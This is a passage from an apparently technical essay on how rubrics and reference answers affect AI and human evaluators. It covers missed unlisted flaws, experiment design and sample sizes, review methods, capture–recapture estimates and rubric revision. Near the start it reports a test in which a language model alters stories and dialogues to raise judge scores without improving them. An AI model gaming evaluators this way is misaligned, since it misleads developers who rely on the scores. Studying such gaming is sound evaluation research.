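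In a second test, focused on the loopholes, a language model altered stories and role-played dialogues to raise their scores without making them meaningfully better. The researchers counted how often a score rose by more than a set amount. For stories, this happened 8 to 12 percentage points more often than with unaltered work, depending on the judge. For dialogues, it happened no more often than usual with three of the judges, but 12 points more often with DeepSeek-R1 and 15 points more often with QwQ-32B, both of which reason at length before answering. The paper calls the effect on dialogues negligible, but this is true only for the other three judges.

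Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the lower figures for dialogues to the rubric, under which judges deduct points for specific faults, whereas they score stories on more general judgements. That is plausible, but the test compares altered work with unaltered work and does not compare judges with and without a rubric. A judge with no rubric might have liked the altered stories just as much. Some of the alterations may also have improved the stories, in which case a higher score was correct.

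References had a larger effect in mathematics. The researchers took solutions in which a judge had correctly located the error, then had a model rewrite the steps in the style of the official solution, leaving the error in place. GPT-4o-mini failed to locate the error in 55% of the rewritten solutions, compared with 8% without the rewriting. The other four judges failed in 27% to 40% of the rewritten solutions. The error looked more convincing in the reference's style, but this test also lacked judges without the reference, and the polished notation might have hidden the error from them too.

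Researchers gave a judge role-played dialogues containing up to 20 faults, each of which matched a criterion. When the judge checked all the criteria together, it never reported more than about 15 faults, however many there were. When it checked one group of criteria at a time, it no longer hit this limit, but it reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none. If a judge stops before reporting all the listed faults, it is unlikely to look for unlisted ones. The judges tested all date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have a higher limit.

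### Why tests built from the marking scheme can't settle it

Many tests of AI judges, including Trojan-Bench, plant errors that the marking scheme penalizes. This is a sensible way to check whether a judge applies the scheme, but it can't show whether the scheme makes judges miss other flaws. Because the scheme covers every planted error, judges could get excellent results even if it made them miss everything else.

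The official scores used to test evaluators can also miss flaws that the marking scheme doesn't name, so the test can penalize an evaluator for finding them. Suppose a proof has one error for which the scheme deducts two points out of seven, and a second error that the scheme's author didn't foresee and that deserves another two-point deduction. The official score is five. A judge with the scheme gives five, which counts as correct. A judge without it finds both errors and gives three, which counts as a two-point mistake even though this judge graded the proof more accurately. The same can happen when experts set the official score using the scheme, as they did for ProofBench.

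The HealthBench test by Farrow and colleagues avoids the first difficulty, because its planted errors didn't come from the criteria. But a judge that only marks each criterion as met or unmet can't report an error that no criterion covers, such as a wrong dose. If the original answer and the altered copy get the same score, we can't tell whether the judge noticed the error.

### The missing test

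None of these experiments combines a realistic key, known flaws that the key does not name, and a randomly chosen group of evaluators who work without the key. A test with all three could go as follows.

1. Collect outputs that experts have checked without a key, and plant two flaws in each. The flaws should be about equally serious and equally easy to find, which a small trial without a key can establish.
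2. Write two versions of the key for each output, one that covers only the first flaw and one that covers only the second. Each flaw is then listed for some evaluators and unlisted for others, so a difference between them can't come from one flaw being harder.
3. Randomly give each evaluator one version of the key or no key. Everything else, including the time limit and the form, should be the same.
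4. Ask every evaluator to list all the problems they find and say where each one is, and then to give a score.
5. After the score, ask whether anything else was wrong with the work. If evaluators name the unlisted flaw here but their scores ignore it, they had nowhere to count it.
6. Put the unlisted flaw before the listed one in half the outputs and after it in the other half. If evaluators with the key miss it mainly when it comes later, they are probably stopping early.
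7. Include some outputs with no planted flaws. Otherwise, an evaluator who complains about everything would appear to be the best.

The main result is the share of unlisted flaws that evaluators find with the key, compared with the share of the same flaws they find without it. The gain on listed flaws should appear next to this comparison, because a developer needs both to decide whether to use the key.

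The planted flaws should be ones that matter. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) planted either an out-of-place medical finding or a line from *Doctor Who* in written radiology reports, to see which kind physicians would notice. A misplaced quotation tests attention well, but a developer mainly wants to know about wrong doses and false claims.

Asking about other problems also changes the experiment, because a person who has answered that question once knows to look for flaws outside the key. Hults and colleagues count only the first unexpected object as a true test of inattentional blindness. The researchers could save the question until the evaluator has graded everything, or analyse the first output each person grades separately from the rest. AI judges don't have this problem if each output goes to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier outputs.

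### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose evaluators without a key find 50% of the flaws, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% among those with a key. Using the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of independent judgements in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384.

A slightly more exact formula gives 388. The number rises quickly as the fall gets smaller.

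| Fall in detection of unlisted flaws | Judgements needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 50% to 20% | about 40 |
| From 50% to 30% | about 95 |
| From 50% to 40% | about 390 |
| From 50% to 45% | about 1,570 |

The code experiment with the comments had 43 developers in one group and 42 in the other. It could reliably detect a fall of about 30 percentage points, but had about a 15% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%. The lack of a significant effect is therefore evidence against severe narrowing, but provides almost no evidence about moderate narrowing.

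The judgements must also be independent, and several from the same person usually aren't, because some people find more flaws than others. If each person grades m outputs and judgements by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the researchers need to multiply the required number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten outputs each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 740 judgements from 74 people instead of 390 from 39. The outputs should vary as well, because hundreds of people grading the same five answers would give a precise result about those five and little information about others.

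An AI judge can grade the same output both with and without the key, which reduces the number of outputs the test needs. Suppose that, of all the unlisted flaws, the judge finds 15% only without the key and 5% only with it. The key then lowers detection by ten percentage points, and about 155 outputs are enough for the same 80% chance. The result would apply only to that judge, and running it repeatedly on the same outputs wouldn't replace testing other judges.

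Whether a small drop in the number of unnamed flaws evaluators find matters depends on how much the key covers. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared 739 comments from human reviewers on 240 proposed code changes with ChatGPT-4's reviews of the same changes. ChatGPT-4 recommended about 2.4 times as many changes as the people did, but found only 10% of the problems they had raised. A key made from its reviews would omit the other 90%, though a newer model would probably find more.

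Suppose reviewers find half of all problems unaided, and a key that lists 10% of the problems raises their detection of the listed ones to 90%. For every 100 problems, they would find nine of the ten listed instead of five, a gain of four. A fall of just 4.4 percentage points in detection of the other 90 would cancel that gain. An experiment would need about 2,000 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small. If the key listed half of the problems instead, detection of the rest would have to fall by 40 points to cancel the gain, and a few dozen judgements in each group would probably be enough to detect it.

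## Organising a review to find flaws the key does not name

If a key might draw evaluators' attention away from other flaws, they can look for flaws before they see it. A review could go like this:

1. Read the work without the key. List every flaw, saying where it is, why it is wrong and how much it matters.
2. Open the key and score the work with it, leaving the list as it is.
3. Compare the list with the key, read the work once more, and report every flaw that the key doesn't cover.
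4. Have a second person check each reported flaw, then adjust the score by a rule set in advance.

For the model's answer about summer, an evaluator who knows about southern winters writes "last sentence false" in step 1, awards three out of three in step 2, and reports the mistake in step 3. An evaluator who lacks that knowledge needs a reference answer or a source, because the procedure doesn't help them.

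An AI judge can follow the same steps in separate calls. One call lists flaws without the key, another scores the work with the key, and a third compares the results. The scoring call shouldn't include the list of flaws, because judges tend to adjust their scores to earlier verdicts in the prompt.

### Does the order matter?

The closest evidence on order comes from essay scoring. Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order*, had teachers score 257 middle-school papers on a six-point scale. Some gave an overall score and then scored six traits, such as organization and word choice. Others scored the traits first. Three months later, different teachers gave only one kind of score.

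| Average score | Traits first | Overall first | One kind only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Mean of the six traits | 3.11 | 2.86 | 2.81 |

Singer and LeMahieu conclude that teachers should give the overall score before the trait scores, because it then matches the score teachers give when they judge only the whole. They suggest that scoring the traits first raises scores because each trait gives the teacher another chance to find something good.

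But this explanation doesn't fit the second row. Teachers who scored only the traits had just as many chances, and their average was 0.3 points lower than that of the teachers who scored the traits first. Only six teachers scored the traits first, so they may have been more lenient. Leniency doesn't fully explain the difference either, since their scores for grammar and spelling were almost the same as everyone else's.

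The teachers' comments while scoring are more informative. One who had scored the traits first talked through them for two pages of transcript, then gave the overall score in a single sentence. Another, who had started with the overall score, said it made her second-guess her trait scores. The first judgement seems to influence the next, which is a reason to start with the one that most needs to be independent.

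Regehr and colleagues found no such influence in a 1996 surgical examination. They had 53 trainee surgeons perform simulated operations at eight stations, with two surgeons marking at each. One filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating. The reliability of the ratings across stations was .89 after a checklist and .85 without one. Both kinds of rating predicted a trainee's level of training about equally well, and combining them was not significantly better than using either alone.

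So completing a checklist first neither improved the experts' overall ratings nor visibly harmed them. This is some evidence that step 1 is unnecessary, at least for experts watching a whole performance. But Regehr and colleagues didn't count the individual mistakes each surgeon noticed, and an examiner can rank trainees well while missing some of their mistakes.

The best argument for step 1 is that if the evaluator writes the list before opening the key, the key can't influence it. This requires an extra reading of each answer. If that is too much work for every answer, a developer could do it for a random sample.

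### How a finding changes the score

Evaluators need a rule for flaws outside the key, or some will deduct points for them and others won't. The rule should say in advance what each level of seriousness costs. Otherwise, an evaluator can choose whatever deduction gives the total they already had in mind, as some of Sadler's markers did with their criterion scores. One possible rule is this:

| Confirmed flaw | Effect on the score |
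|---|---|
| A slip that would not mislead anyone | None |
| A false or missing statement that would mislead the reader | Lose a third of the marks |
| An error that could cause serious harm or makes the main conclusion wrong | No more than a quarter of the marks |

The answer about summer would fall from three points to two. The developer should keep both scores, because the first measures how well the answer met the key and the second how good the evaluators think it is. The exact deductions matter less than using the same ones for every answer.

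Grading can still be unfair if another answer to the same question contains the same mistake but goes to an evaluator who doesn't notice it. Once someone confirms a new flaw, evaluators should therefore check all the answers to that question for it before anyone compares the answers' scores.

Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999) studied software inspection in *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*. When an inspector reported a real defect that wasn't on their list, the researchers added it and rechecked the other inspectors' reports for it. Without this step, inspectors would have received no credit for defects the researchers had overlooked.

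### Reading from different standpoints

Several people reviewing the same work can each read it for a different purpose, which software engineers call perspective-based reading. Basili, Green and colleagues tried it in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* with professional developers at NASA who were checking software requirements. One reviewer read as a tester and wrote a test for each requirement, another read as a designer and drafted a design, and a third read as a user and wrote a manual. Each also answered questions while reading. One of the tester's questions was whether another requirement would call for a similar test but a contradictory result.

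Each reviewer worked alone, and the researchers later combined the reviewers' lists for every possible team of three. The table gives the average share of known defects that a team found.

| Run and type of document | Usual method | Different standpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1994, general | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| 1994, NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| 1995, general | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| 1995, NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% |

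The differences were statistically significant only in 1995, after the researchers had improved the documents and the training. Everyone used the usual method first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

Dividing the work may also explain less of it than the name suggests. On the general documents in 1995, the average reviewer working alone improved from 24.6% of the defects to 32.1%. If three reviewers found defects independently of one another, that improvement alone would raise a team's share from

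1 − (1 − 0.246)³ ≈ 57% to 1 − (1 − 0.321)³ ≈ 69%.

This is a rise of 12 points, compared with the 14 the researchers observed, so most of the benefit could have come from each person reading more actively.

Laitenberger and colleagues compared reading from different standpoints with using a checklist. Eighteen programmers on a training course, none of whom had inspected software before, looked for defects in the designs of two systems. Each programmer used the checklist on one system and read the other as a designer, a tester or an implementer. Teams of three found 58% of the defects when they read from different standpoints and 43% when they used the checklist. Including meetings, they spent 56 minutes per defect when they read from different standpoints and 132 minutes when they used the checklist.

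These results favour reviewing from different standpoints, but there were only about six teams. The researchers had also helped develop this version of the method, and they wrote the checklist they compared it with because they couldn't find an existing one. A better checklist might have narrowed the gap.

In a larger study at Bosch Telecom, *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) had 60 professional developers inspect code. Pairs again found more defects when their members read from different standpoints than when they used a checklist. The researchers argue that checklists come from past defects, so inspectors who use them overlook new kinds. That would be a direct example of a key causing reviewers to miss unlisted flaws, but the researchers offer it as a reason to expect a difference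 and did not measure it.

Ciolkowski (2009), however, combined the available experiments in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* and found no clear benefit from assigning reviewers different standpoints. On requirements documents, teams whose members took different standpoints did better than teams with no method but worse than teams using checklists. He also found strong signs of researcher bias, which makes the most impressive individual results harder to trust.

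The method is still worth trying on AI output, because it gives reviewers something to do besides tick off criteria. For an answer to a medical question, one reviewer could write down exactly what a patient would do after reading it. Another could work out each dose from a standard reference, and a third could look up every cited study. The developer should compare their findings with those of the same number of reviewers without assigned roles, since the roles may add little.

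### Estimating what remains unseen

Reviewers can estimate how many flaws they have missed by comparing their lists. The method, capture–recapture, comes from biologists who estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch. According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers started using it for inspections in 1992.

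Suppose two reviewers work independently. One finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found 8 of the first one's 12 flaws, or two-thirds. If that reviewer finds two-thirds of all flaws, then 10 is two-thirds of the total, and the total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different flaws, so about one remains.

This simple formula is unreliable for small numbers and fails completely when the lists have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. A correction by the statistician Chapman avoids both problems:

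(12 + 1) × (10 + 1) / (8 + 1) − 1 ≈ 14.9.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, recommend this version after simulating 48 kinds of inspection 1,000 times each. They judged each estimate by whether it led to the right decision about reinspecting a document, which is a more forgiving test than accuracy. Suppose a document has 30 defects, inspectors have found 20, and the developer wants to find at least 57%. An estimate of 24 defects is 20% too low, but it still leads to the correct decision to stop.

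The number of defects is harder to estimate in real inspections than in simulated ones. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested several models on reviews from the NASA experiments, where they knew the number of defects. The estimates were usually too low, and no model was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers. With four or five, the type of model they recommend had a typical error of 5% to 16%. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used documents from a university course and reports estimates that were too low after one inspection and too high after two. The estimates were still useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

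Estimates of the total number of flaws based on the overlap between two reviewers' lists tend to be too low, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Both reviewers find the easy ones, so their lists overlap a lot and they seem to have found nearly everything. A shared key has the same effect, because it makes the flaws it names easy to find for everyone who has it.

This example has 20 flaws, and the key lists ten of them. Without the key, a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each flaw. With the key, the chance is 90% for a listed flaw and 10% for an unlisted one. Either way, a reviewer finds ten flaws on average. The table applies the simple formula to these averages. In its last row, the two reviewers have different keys, each listing the ten flaws that the other omits.

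| Two reviewers | Flaws in common | Found together | Estimated total (true total 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the key | 5.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| One has the key | 5.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| Both have the same key | 8.2 | 11.8 | 12.2 |
| Each has a different key | 1.8 | 18.2 | 55.6 |

When both reviewers have the same key, the estimate is that less than half a flaw remains, but about eight do. Giving the key to only one of them corrects the estimate, and the pair also finds more flaws. This is a good reason to have some reviewers work without the key throughout, not just for the first reading. In practice the estimate would still be somewhat low, because the flaws that a key's author thinks of are often the ones that reviewers notice unaided.

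In the last row, two reviewers who look for different things find the most flaws, but their lists hardly overlap, so the estimate is nearly three times too high. A developer who assigns reviewers different standpoints should base the estimate on other reviewers who have no assigned roles.

Someone also has to remove false complaints before counting. If each reviewer in the first example had added two false complaints, the estimate would have risen from 15 to 14 × 12 / 8 = 21. A single answer usually has too few flaws for the calculation, so it is better to combine the counts from a batch of similar answers. Two copies of the same AI judge are a poor choice of reviewers, because they are likely to miss the same flaws.

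A developer with only one reviewer can plant flaws instead. If the reviewer finds 8 of 10 planted flaws and 12 real ones, the estimated number of real flaws is 12 / 0.8 = 15. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted defects are usually much easier to find than real ones. The estimate would then be too low again.

### Criteria that change during grading

The flaws that reviewers report should eventually go into the key. This happens partly without a plan, because people change their minds about what matters as they grade. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this "criteria drift". They noticed it while studying EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria for AI output and check an AI judge against their own grades. Grading requires criteria but also helps people work them out, and some criteria depend on the particular outputs people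 have seen.

Evaluators probably can't write a complete key before looking at outputs. The same evaluator may also judge the first and last answers in a pile by different standards. Evaluators could grade a small batch for practice, agree on any changes to the key, and then grade everything again from the beginning. If their criteria change later, they should write down the change and return to the earlier answers instead of applying the new standard only to the rest.

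### New criteria from comparing outputs

A language model can also look for missing criteria while another model is training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start with a human-written rubric for each prompt. At each training step, they pair eight answers from the current model with eight from a comparison model, either the model before training or the model one step earlier. Another model, o3-mini, lists the differences within each pair and turns those that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria. After o3-mini merges duplicates, about eight criteria remain, and the judge scores the answers with both the old and new criteria.

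One of the paper's examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds a useful remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. The original rubric scores them equally, but comparing them can reveal the difference.

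Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that the true value of an answer is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria. The error in the training update is then at most

S × (total weight of the missing criteria),

where S depends on the model and not on the rubric. Adding a missing criterion therefore lowers the limit on the error. This holds only if the new criterion belongs on the complete list and has the right weight. The proof doesn't cover criteria that o3-mini gets wrong.

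They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several versions of the rubric. The table gives its scores on new prompts with human-written rubrics and how often an AI judge preferred its answers on AlpacaEval, a public test of general helpfulness.

| Rubric used in training | General prompts | Expert prompts | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
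| With fixed general requirements | 59.4 | 39.7 | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| With criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| With criteria from comparisons, original model | 62.7 | 41.4 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| With criteria from comparisons, one step earlier | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

New criteria improved the scores even though the rubrics used for testing didn't include them. On those prompts, comparing answers raised the scores only slightly more than examining them one at a time. Comparison had a clearer advantage on public tests, including AlpacaEval and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions (about 38% correct, compared with 34%). On AlpacaEval, the gain over the human-written rubric was about eight points but shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points after adjusting for answer length, so much of it may reflect longer answers.

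None of these measures counts the flaws that the original rubric left out, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method reduces them. In the medical training experiment by Ryu and colleagues, new criteria derived from comparing outputs did little to stop the model from getting worse.

The method also misses mistakes that both answers in a pair share. If both say that the whole world has summer in June, the method finds no difference and adds no criterion. Models that share training often share mistakes, so this could happen regularly. Rezaei and colleagues also tell o3-mini not to introduce criteria from its own knowledge, which prevents irrelevant additions but stops it from correcting a shared mistake. A person who reads a sample of the answers without the rubric could catch some of these mistakes.

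### Comparing scores from before and after a revision

A score can be interpreted only alongside the version of the key that produced it. Suppose model A scores 80% with the first version of a key. Evaluators then add criteria for newly found flaws, and model B scores 74% with the second version. When the evaluators rescore A's saved answers with the second version, A gets 68%, which is six points below B on the same criteria.

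If rescoring all the old answers is impractical, the developer can rescore a random sample of each model's answers and adjust that model's score by how far the sample's average moves. Using the same adjustment for every model isn't safe, because a new criterion may concern a mistake that only one of them makes.

Comparing the models with the same key may still be unfair if the new criteria all came from flaws in A's answers, because the key then penalizes A's typical mistakes but not B's. Reviewers should search both models' answers with equal care before the new version is final. The developer should then compare the models on new prompts, since the criteria may fit only the answers that reviewers have already seen.

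Revising a key often makes it hard to track a model's progress. Rezaei and colleagues kept their test rubrics fixed while the training rubrics changed, so scores from different stages of training were comparable. A developer can likewise keep one version of a key fixed to track scores and revise another as reviewers find new flaws. The fixed version still won't cover flaws its author left out, so a rising score on it should prompt a new review without the key.
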